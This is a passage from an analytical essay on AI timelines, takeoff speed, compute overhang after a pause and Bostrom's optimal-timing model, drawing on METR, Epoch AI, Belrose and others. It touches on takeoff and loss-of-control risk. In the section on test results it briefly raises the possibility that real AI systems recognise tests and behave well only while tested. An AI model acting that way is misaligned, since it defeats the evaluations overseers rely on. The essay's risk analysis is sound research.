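According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in compute does not explain this. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Its estimate of the current pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. According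 to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the earlier pace is that of March 2024 to October 2025, and METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about it.

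There is more evidence on individual productivity, but it is less consistent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code is not the same as more research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that an eightfold rise implies researchers are more than twice as productive if the code is as good and concise as before, but some of his colleagues disagree.

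Anthropic staff estimated their average gain from one model, Mythos, at about fourfold. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts this figure because it comes from an informal survey weighted towards heavy users of AI. He cites a 1.6-fold estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and adds that the effect on overall progress is even smaller because research also needs compute. Participants in a METR (2026) survey reported that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold.

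Other measurements are also hard to interpret. METR's study found that AI made software developers only 4% to 20% faster, but METR (2026) considers this a likely lower bound because 30% to 50% of the developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Epoch AI estimated how long the work of 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex project would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors did more than 24 hours' worth on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. These figures overstate the time saved, because without AI they would have chosen to build less.

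AI therefore speeds up AI research noticeably, though probably by less than its users believe. By Davidson's formula, AI that does between a fifth and a half of research tasks would double research output. METR measured improvement in models, not research output, so the comparison is loose. But if it is roughly right, takeoff as Davidson measures it has already begun in AI research at Anthropic. In his original simulations, the median time from automating a fifth of AI research tasks to automating all of them is 4.3 years.

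Other extrapolations give shorter timelines. Kokotajlo estimated in the summer that AI doubles the speed of coding, that the gain over normal speed (the multiplier minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, simple extrapolation gives AI far beyond human ability within a year.

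Cotra's extrapolation may well fail, since it assumes there will be no obstacles. Still, the evidence fits short timelines better than it fits the hope that short timelines will bring a slow takeoff. If research speeds up step by step before AGI, a sudden jump is less likely, but the steps can follow one another very quickly.

### How strong would the link have to be?

Some illustrative scores, where a higher score means a better outcome, show how much the link has to achieve.

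| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | 70 | 30 |
| **Long timelines** | 80 | 40 |

Suppose a slow takeoff has a 60% chance with short timelines and a 40% chance with long ones. Short timelines then score 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54, and long timelines score 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56. Short timelines still score lower, even though a slow takeoff is 20 percentage points more likely with them.

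Long timelines are worth 10 points more than short ones at either takeoff speed, and a slow takeoff is worth 40 points more than a fast one. Short timelines therefore score higher overall only if they raise the chance of a slow takeoff by more than 10/40, or 25 percentage points. If long timelines were worth only 5 points more, the threshold would be 12.5 percentage points. Forethought expects the opposite link, with long timelines making a slow takeoff more likely. For example, if the chance of a slow takeoff is 40% after short timelines and 60% after long ones, short timelines score 46 and long timelines score 64.

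Davidson's results can be used to estimate roughly what hurrying could achieve. Half of his original simulations have a takeoff longer than 2.9 years, which we can count as slow. If developers add a full year to every takeoff by taking up chips early, the share of slow takeoffs rises from 50% to about 65%. A full year is a generous assumption for takeoffs that would have lasted only months. With the scores above, the expected score is 0.65 × 70 + 0.35 × 30 = 56 for hurrying and 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 for waiting.

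## Does slowing AI now lead to a sudden jump later?

OpenAI hoped that an early AGI would arrive with a smaller compute overhang. Opponents of a pause often argue that holding AI back would create a larger one. Suppose governments stop companies from training larger models for two years, while chips and algorithms keep improving. When the restriction ends, companies can use all these improvements at once, and AI may make two years' worth of progress within months. Matthew Barnett, who took part in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, warned in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that capabilities could "jump up almost overnight", and that a longer pause would make the jump larger.

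Unused chips also matter because training a model takes far more chips than running it. One reader of *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and can run on about 8. At that rate, the chips that trained it could run more than a thousand copies. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues against hurrying to build powerful AI while chips are still scarce, because researchers are too far from solving alignment.

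### Full catch-up or a permanent delay?

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, companies return to the curve they would have followed without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old speed from where it stopped, so a two-year pause leaves AI two years behind permanently. He thinks the actual outcome would fall between the two, but doesn't know where.

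In both models, the pause never gives anyone more capable AI earlier than they would have had it otherwise. Even after full catch-up, AI in 2029 is only as good as it would have been without the pause, and until then it is worse. Any harm from the overhang must therefore come from faster progress during catch-up, which gives people less time with each new level of ability.

An example with invented dates shows when that matters. Suppose that without a pause, AGI would arrive in January 2028 and AI far beyond human ability would follow two years later. Now suppose governments halt all progress from January 2027 to January 2029. The table shows what happens depending on how much of the lost progress companies regain as soon as the pause ends.

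| | AGI | AI far beyond human ability | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | January 2028 | January 2030 | 24 months |
| Pause, nothing regained | January 2030 | January 2032 | 24 months |
| Pause, half regained | January 2029 | January 2031 | 24 months |
| Pause, three quarters regained | January 2029 | July 2030 | 18 months |
| Pause, everything regained | January 2029 | January 2030 | 12 months |

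If companies regain half or less, people gain at least a year before AGI and lose none of the takeoff. If companies regain three quarters, people gain 12 months before AGI and lose 6 months of takeoff, which is a good trade only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months before it (*k* < 2). If companies regain everything, AI jumps past AGI to a level halfway through the takeoff. People then gain 12 months before AGI and lose 12 months of takeoff, which is a bad trade if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it.

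Defenders of a pause reply that its first-order effect is delay and that the overhang is only a second-order effect. Anyone who opposes a pause because of the overhang should therefore show that the harm from a steeper climb outweighs the benefit of the delay. That is a reasonable starting requirement, but it is easier to meet when *k* is high. If *k* is 10, the pause in the example does harm once companies regain more than 55% of what they lost.

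The overhang also matters less if the pause ends long before AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can assume that by the early 2030s, companies will have caught up from a 2027 pause. The pause then wouldn't shorten the takeoff, but it wouldn't delay AGI either.

### How large would the gap be?

The gap depends on what keeps growing while training runs stay the same size. The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The last column converts each two-year gap into months of normal growth in training compute.

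| What grows | Growth per year | Gap after two years | Months of normal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the best language models, on its past trend | 5-fold | 25-fold | 24 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 14 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 2.2-fold | 6 |

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold a year for growth in training compute, which would make the two-year gap 16- to 36-fold.

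The gap reaches 25-fold only if companies keep increasing their spending on chips as fast as before, even though they cannot yet use them for larger training runs. If they spend the same amount each year, only better chips widen the gap, to about 2-fold. The difference is this large because most of the growth in training compute since 2010 has come from higher spending, according to Epoch AI.

Companies would probably keep buying many of the chips under a cap on training, because they could still serve more customers, which also takes chips. Other buyers would stay in the market too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to uses such as recommending social media posts, generating images and doing biology research. Once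 the cap ended, developers could rent some of that capacity.

Longer pauses widen the gap less than the 5-fold trend suggests. If the trend held, a five-year pause would create a gap of more than 3,000-fold, but developers could hardly have kept up that trend even without a pause. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples. They would hold about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow little faster than the supply of chips.

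### What would keep companies from catching up at once?

A company can have enough chips for an enormous training run and still be unable to carry it out. Stein-Perlman points out that companies learn from each increase in scale. A run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the company had completed one a tenth that size a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better.

The chips also have to be installed in a large cluster. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a large cluster typically takes one to two years to build, although xAI finished its Colossus cluster in 122 days. Companies that knew when a pause would end could have their clusters ready by then. If it ended unexpectedly, they might need another year or more before they could use their chips, unless they could convert data centres built to serve customers.

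A pause also interrupts the feedback loops that speed up AI progress. Better AI helps with research, brings in money for chips, attracts staff and produces data for training the next model. Stein-Perlman concludes that full catch-up is less realistic than it would be if progress depended on chips alone. His point has become stronger since 2023, because METR now attributes much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. During a pause, researchers could still use their existing models, but not the better ones that would otherwise have followed.

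In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause of this kind. He starts from AI that has automated software engineering and assumes that reaching AI that dominates the best human experts would normally take 18 months. In the model, a company's compute doubles every six months. Its research speed grows with the square root of its compute, so that speed doubles every year. AI also makes research more productive as it improves.

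Suppose the company pauses for the first year. If the research it would have done that year counts as 1 unit, the full 18 months would have produced 1.83 units. After the pause the company works at the second year's pace, 2 units a year, so it needs about 11 months to do the same research instead of 18. It finishes 23 months after the starting point, 5 months later than without the pause, so it has regained 7 of the 12 months it lost. Every milestone still arrives later than it would have. Gan assumes that compute grows just as fast during the pause, so his estimate of the time regained is probably too high for a pause that discourages investment in chips.

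### How bad is fast progress that comes late?

Stein-Perlman asks how much better it is to spread two years' worth of progress over two years than to have none for two years and then all of it at once. He thinks the sudden jump is worse when very dangerous AI is near, for much the same reasons that others give for a high *k*.

Gan finds that a fast climb can be safer under some assumptions. In his main scenario, a company at full speed has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. Part of the risk in his model comes from each month a capable AI is in use, and after the pause the company spends fewer months at each of the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company spends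 it with an AI that is already dangerous.

To get this result, Gan assumes that advancing from one level to the next is equally dangerous at any speed. Many people who worry about an overhang would reject that assumption. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, as it might if companies skipped tests or had no time to learn from mistakes, an early pause could raise the risk as well. Gan acknowledges this and notes that Nick Bostrom includes a compute overhang in his list of ways a pause can backfire.

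### Would the restriction end suddenly?

An overhang can do harm only if someone can use it, so Stein-Perlman asks whether companies could evade a cap on training and whether the cap might end abruptly. Companies might evade it by moving abroad or by hiding training runs, and small runs are much harder to detect than large ones. The cap might end because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a foreign rival makes a breakthrough.

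Even people who favour a slowdown think an agreement could collapse. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposal for an agreement between the United States and China on AI. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan's own analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, which is equivalent to about 6% a year.

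In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) expects that political pressure would probably bring a pause to a sudden end. Belrose assumes that a realistic pause would leave out some countries and hardware research. As the other countries began to catch up, voters and companies in the pausing countries would demand a quick end to the restrictions. Lifting them gradually would help only partly, since the hardware that companies could legally use would still grow faster than without the pause.

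She estimates the overhang from the price of chips. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the same money buys 16 times as much compute after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. But if training compute normally grows 5-fold a year, a 16-fold increase is less than two years of growth. At Epoch AI's newer rate for performance per dollar, the ten-year increase would be about 54-fold, or two and a half years of growth. Cheaper chips alone would let companies make up only about a quarter of the time lost in a ten-year pause. For a larger jump, they would also need to spend far more than before the pause, or have bought the chips already.

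Belrose has other objections to a pause. Like OpenAI, she thinks safety research needs the most capable models, and she says alignment research was mostly theoretical and achieved little before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. The comparison with that period is weaker now, because a pause would leave researchers with much better models than GPT-4, the best available when she wrote. She also expects the least cautious researchers to work for laboratories in countries that don't pause, and those countries' governments to invest more to get ahead. If that happened, a pause could bring dangerous AI earlier, which an overhang alone cannot do.

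A pausing country cannot both suffer the full overhang and permanently lose its lead, unless a rival does something irreversible during the pause. A full overhang means that its companies catch up completely once the pause ends, which puts them back where they would have been. If they instead stay two years behind, rivals may overtake them, but there is no sudden jump.

David Manheim, who had also written for the debate, agreed with Belrose that a temporary stop followed by the removal of all limits would make a fast takeoff more likely, but said nobody was proposing that. He wanted governments to begin by monitoring compute and confirming that existing laws apply to AI, then negotiate an international agreement that would block dangerous models and permit those that developers had shown to be safe.

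Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't ensure a lasting agreement will follow. If negotiations failed, the world would be left with the partial pause she feared. She also opposed a successful global ban, guessing that the powers needed to enforce it would bring a 30–40% chance of tyranny. Manheim pointed to treaties that he thought had mostly contained the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a world government.

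Manheim is right that the overhang argument doesn't apply to limits that stay in place or that governments lift only for AI shown to be safe. But the people who propose a pause won't decide how it ends, so they need a plan in case it fails early. For example, Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports that the chip company Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips.

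### Has this happened with other technologies?

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical examples of overhang and found no good ones. He examined several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and from 21 case studies of technological progress. To count as an overhang, a case had to show steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The pause had to be caused by something outside the technology, and the rapid growth by inputs that had improved during the pause.

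The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and apart from a record in 1947, there was little more until 1963. Engines improved greatly meanwhile, but jet engines were at first reserved for military aircraft and were not widely available to private buyers until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast progress followed, but the record did not quite return to its old trend before progress paused again.

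Optical cables fit the graph better. Their capacity stopped growing for a while and then returned to its earlier trend, because engineers needed three design changes to work together before the next generation of cables was useful. Particle accelerators also had slow periods that ended with new designs. But the obstacles in both cases were technical, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a government lifts a ban.

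Heninger also considered alcohol prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933. Industry in general became more efficient during those years, and producers abroad kept making alcohol, so American producers might have restarted with much lower costs. He found no usable data on costs. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price, but drinking also depends on habits and incomes.

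For nuclear power, he looked at what people expect if governments relax the rules. Reactors were becoming cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power argue that looser rules could cut costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. Full catch-up would mean costs falling at once to where decades of further improvement would have taken them, and supporters don't expect that.

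Heninger offers three explanations for the lack of examples. First, governments rarely lift restrictions completely. In 1974, for instance, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the ban in 1975, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. Second, a ban drives away investors and staff, who may not return when it ends. Third, a ban reduces demand for the technology's main input, so the input improves more slowly.

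His last explanation is weaker if a cap covers only training, since companies would still need chips to run AI. The loss of investors and staff also seems less likely while more than a billion people use AI and pay for much of its development. His point about incomplete repeal applies more directly to AI, though it assumes the government that imposed the restriction can still enforce it. If China left an agreement with the United States, the American restrictions could disappear much faster than an ordinary regulation would.

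The search also provides limited evidence, even though it covered several hundred graphs. Only technologies that governments or wars held back while their inputs kept improving can test the argument, and Heninger found very few of them. The closest match, the land speed record, did grow rapidly once it was no longer held back, even though few people had much money to spend on record-breaking cars. Heninger claims only that a jump shouldn't be treated as the default outcome, and his survey is a good reason to accept that. He still considers a jump plausible.

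Hardware already in place can help a technology spread faster even when there has been no ban. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because many homes and offices already had computers and modems. The web had required a new invention, so its spread is more like what might follow a late discovery that makes AGI possible than what might follow the end of a pause.

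### What do restrictions on China's chips reveal?

The closest thing to a real cap on AI compute is the US export controls on advanced chips for China, which began in 2022. They have not stopped Chinese companies from improving their AI. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, researchers found smarter ways to use limited compute, which led to surprising improvements in models such as DeepSeek's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the best cybersecurity score of any model that people can download and run themselves. The best closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier.

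*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. The paper catalogues improvements in algorithms and estimates how much compute researchers needed to discover each one. About half of the improvements would still have been possible if regulators had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. A limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips per project would have had a similar effect.

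This makes a cap on compute less like the complete halt in the earlier table. AI keeps improving under the cap as researchers find better algorithms, and companies use much of that progress as it comes. The delay is shorter, and only the extra chips add to the jump at the end. But the jump starts from more capable AI, and a 6-fold increase in compute could push that AI past a dangerous level that today's AI would not reach with the same increase.

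The Chinese experience doesn't test what happens when a cap ends. Chinese companies could also learn from the published work and products of American ones, while under a worldwide cap nobody would be ahead. A better test would be how quickly Chinese companies close the gap once they can buy many more chips. If they needed a year or two to put the chips to use, an overnight jump after a pause would look unlikely.

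### Slowing down without building an overhang

Some ways of slowing AI don't build up a stock of unused compute. Stein-Perlman's examples are raising the cost of compute and slowing the spread of ideas. If governments limited the production of AI chips instead of their use, companies would have no growing stock of chips to switch to training when the limit ended. They would have to wait for factories to make more. Belrose doubts that governments could restrict hardware research, since people also use the same kinds of chips for games and science.

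A cap on training could also rise gradually. If it rose 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, training compute would grow more slowly than the 5-fold trend, but the unused share of new chips would stay roughly constant. A rising cap could also end a pause more gently. After a two-year halt, training compute would be 25-fold below its old trend, and a cap that rose 10-fold a year would take about four and a half years to close the gap. On a logarithmic scale, compute would grow about 40% faster than usual during that time. Belrose is therefore right that progress would be faster than normal during a phase-out, but the speed-up is small compared with regaining two years at once.

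Plan A does nearly the opposite. Companies would stop improving AI software around 2030, just before AI could rapidly improve itself, but would keep adding chips. Forethought warns that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes rapid self-improvement about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, self-improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks. In 2040, it might take less than a day. Companies could also use every algorithm the agreement had banned.

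One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that more compute cannot speed up everything. If researchers have to wait a week for the result of an experiment, more chips won't shorten the wait. To compress a year of progress into a day, they would have to find a way around almost every such delay immediately. The objection makes the figure for 2040 hard to believe, but a year of progress could still take only a few months.

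The AI Futures Project's Plan A tries to guard against this danger. The United States would put nearly all its data centres where China could destroy them, and China would put nearly all of its own where the United States could destroy them, so that neither could gain by breaking the agreement. Forethought doubts that either government would detect a violation and respond quickly enough, especially when destroying the other side's data centres would mean losing its own.

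How much the overhang matters also depends on how dangerous AI would be without the agreement. If rapid self-improvement were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it faster would add little risk. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented rapid self-improvement, and the risk of extinction were 10%, building so many chips could make things much worse.

Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. One drawback is that progress through software may lead to smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read, whereas more compute lets developers use large models that reason in readable text. Another is that secret projects can copy software more easily than they can acquire chips. But if limiting chips proved to be a mistake, governments could allow more, whereas if they had allowed too many, they would have to persuade owners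 to destroy chips.

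## Should a slowdown come now or be saved until AGI exists?

If a month during takeoff does as much good as several months before it, developers might do best to save any slowdown until AGI exists. Bostrom (2026) reaches roughly that conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). His reason for pushing on now and slowing later differs from OpenAI's. He weighs deaths from ordinary causes during a delay against the risk that safety researchers remove in that time, and his calculations don't include takeoff speed.

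Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom doesn't separate it sharply from AGI, so "launch" below means deploying either one at scale.

### Launch now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people can launch superintelligence today or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Where *x* is the chance that it goes badly, launching raises life expectancy if

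(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill them anyway.

The threshold is so high because 1,400 is much larger than 40. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%. The model also assumes everyone gets the longer life. One reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the treatments might go only to the rich. If one person in a hundred received them, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the threshold would fall to about 25%.

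### A simple rule for waiting

Developers can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. How long they should wait depends mainly on two rates: the yearly death rate *m* and the rate *r* at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. A simplified version of Bostrom's model ignores the years people live before launch and counts only their chance of reaching a good outcome. For someone alive today, that chance is

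e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*rt*)),

where *t* is the wait in years and *p* is the risk of launching today. The first factor is the chance of living until launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Their product is highest when the remaining risk has fallen to

*m* / (*m* + *r*).

If the current risk is *P*, another year of research lowers it by about *rP*. But a share *m* of people die during that year, a fraction 1 − *P* of whom would have survived a launch. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as *rP* is larger than *m*(1 − *P*).

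Bostrom sets *m* at 1/40, or 0.025. If *r* is 0.10 and the risk is 50%, waiting another year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points, while deaths during that year offset 1.25 points of the gain. Once the risk falls to 20%, the gain from waiting and the loss from deaths are both 2 points, and it is time to launch. The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50%.

| *r* | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait by the simplified rule | Wait by Bostrom's full formula |
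|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71% | None | None |
| 0.10 | 20% | 9.2 years | 9.5 years |
| 0.50 | 5% | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |

The full formula, in Appendix A of the paper, also includes the years before launch. It replaces the *m* in the numerator with *m* − *m*₁, where *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The two formulas' answers differ by only a few months because a decade of ordinary life is short compared with 1,400 years.

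Bostrom's tables give safety progress as the percentage by which risk falls each year. A 50% fall corresponds to an *r* of about 0.69, for which he gives a wait of 3.9 years. A reader who recomputed the tables found one error. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the table lists a best wait of 14.3 years, but the corrected figure of 31.4 years matches the formula.

Very slow and very fast progress in reducing risk both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, waiting removes too little risk to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it is very fast, the risk is soon low. But launching early after slow progress is a desperate choice. In the first row of the table, people accept a roughly 50% chance of extinction because they don't expect the odds to improve much in their lifetimes.

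Bostrom then adds three refinements. He values future years 3% less for each year of delay, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and counts each extra year of life for less than the one before. The table shows the best length of delay as he adds these one by one, given a starting risk of 50%.

| | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
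| Years of life only | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years also count for less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

He concludes that such changes do not overturn the basic result. This holds if safety research makes good progress. If it makes little, the best wait jumps from zero to 29 years and back to zero, depending on how someone values years in the distant future. Even with all three refinements and 10% progress a year, launching at the model's best time carries a 21% chance of killing everyone.

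His death rate is also too high for short waits. By his own figure, 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years, since most people alive today will die decades from now. With *m* at 0.008 and *r* at 0.10, the simplified rule gives a wait of 19 years instead of 9. The right wait is probably somewhat shorter than 19 years, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

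### Slow progress before AGI, fast progress after it

None of this shows whether to wait before AGI exists or afterwards. For that, Bostrom assumes that safety research moves at different speeds at different times. Before AGI, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can study the actual system and use it as a research assistant, so he expects a burst of progress. The easiest problems then run out. One of his eight scenarios has these stages:

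| Stage | Length | Fall in risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5 years | 5% |
| Just after AGI | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% |
| After that | Indefinite | 2% |

In Bostrom's scenario, a short pause after AGI is extremely valuable, but a long one is not. The remaining risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months after AGI, a drop that would take nearly 13 years at the pace before AGI. Bostrom is in effect assuming a value for *k*, the number of months before takeoff that do as much good as one month during it. His *k* is about 23 for the first few months after AGI, between 5 and 6 for the following year, 1 for the next five years, and less than 1 after that.

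The next table gives the best launch dates in this scenario. In the middle columns, AGI arrives in five years whatever anyone does, while in the last column developers can make it arrive sooner.

| Risk of launching today | Best pause after AGI | Launch, AGI in 5 years | Launch, AGI can come sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | In 5.3 years | In 4 months |
| 20% | 9 months | In 5.8 years | In 1.3 years |
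| 50% | 1.3 years | In 6.3 years | In 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | In 7.2 years | In 7.2 years |
| 95% | 5 years | In 10 years | In 10 years |

At a starting risk of 50%, the best policy in the model is to build AGI today, if that were possible, and then pause for 16 months before launching it. The risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with 20% if AGI came in five years and developers also paused for 16 months. In the model, the benefit of launching five years sooner outweighs the extra 6 percentage points of risk.

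At 80% risk, the model's best launch date is about seven years from now, whether AGI is five or 20 years away. If AGI is five years away, developing it on schedule and then pausing for 2.2 years reaches that date, so hurrying gains nothing. If AGI is 20 years away, hurrying would help. "Swift to harbor" is therefore advice for people who think the risk is moderate or that AGI is far off. Someone who thinks the risk is high and expects AGI by 2030 can use the same model to argue against any acceleration.

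### Letting test results decide

A further version of the model drops the assumption that developers know how dangerous their system is. When AGI arrives, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, the developers update their beliefs about the risk and either launch or keep working.

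Such tests separate terrible systems from passable ones, but not good ones from mediocre ones. Suppose a system's risk is equally likely to be 10% or 80%. Passing one test raises the probability that the risk is 10% from 50% to 82%. If the two possibilities are 10% and 20%, passing one test raises it only to 53%, and passing five raises it to 64% if the risk stays the same from test to test.

In the scenario with AGI in five years, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, where AGI is available immediately, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers no longer have to hold back a system that keeps passing its tests. The average risk at launch then rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, but the overall result is still better by Bostrom's measure.

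A fixed date for ending a pause is therefore worse than a rule that responds to evidence. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if decision-makers let the results change their plans. The results must also reflect how a system behaves outside the tests. In Bostrom's model, a system cannot recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, but Pachocki's account of models getting better at manipulating their own reasoning suggests that real systems might.

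### Whose lives count?

In his calculations, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but the loss of all later generations does not make it worse.

Even people alive today would want different launch dates. By the simplified rule, if the starting risk is 50% and *r* is 0.10, someone with about 10 years left (*m* = 0.1) should want an immediate launch, while someone with about 60 years left should want to wait more than 12 years. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait, because old, ill and poor people have less to lose and less time to spare. Others might want to delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but he thinks such concerns roughly cancel out, since younger people also love their parents and grandparents.

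Counting future generations changes the answer much more. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival can use the same rule, but *m* becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly weighs the danger of deploying superintelligence against the protection it could give from threats such as engineered pandemics. The table uses an invented figure of 0.1% a year for *m*.

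| What counts | *m* | Wait if *r* = 0.10 | Wait if *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 2.5% a year | 9 years | None |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% a year | 39 years | 170 years |

If safety progress is slow, the advice changes from launching immediately to waiting more than 150 years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if AI is much more dangerous than all other threats combined, and to increase it otherwise. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best for future generations if they make survival more likely. In the new paper, he leaves that perspective for later work.

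Partial concern for future generations is enough to change the result. One reader of the forum version reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, people who care only about themselves do best to wait 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to settle for 1,008 years could wait 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Every launch date in Bostrom's basic table became at least four years later, so none was immediate. The method is crude, as the reader admitted, because it assumes how much people would sacrifice instead of measuring it, but a tenth of a thousand-year life is hardly an extreme sacrifice.

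Other readers criticised the person-affecting view itself. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that are not measured by years of healthy life, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another reader argued that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality.

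Bostrom replied that he considers the view one component of a plausible ethics, not correct on its own. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. But governments don't have to value all possible people equally to regard extinction as far worse than eight billion separate deaths. Some of his conclusions are also worded too broadly for his premises. He calls surgery the right analogy for developing superintelligence without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. Extinction, unlike a patient's death in surgery, would also prevent all future generations from existing.

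### The objection from footnote 21

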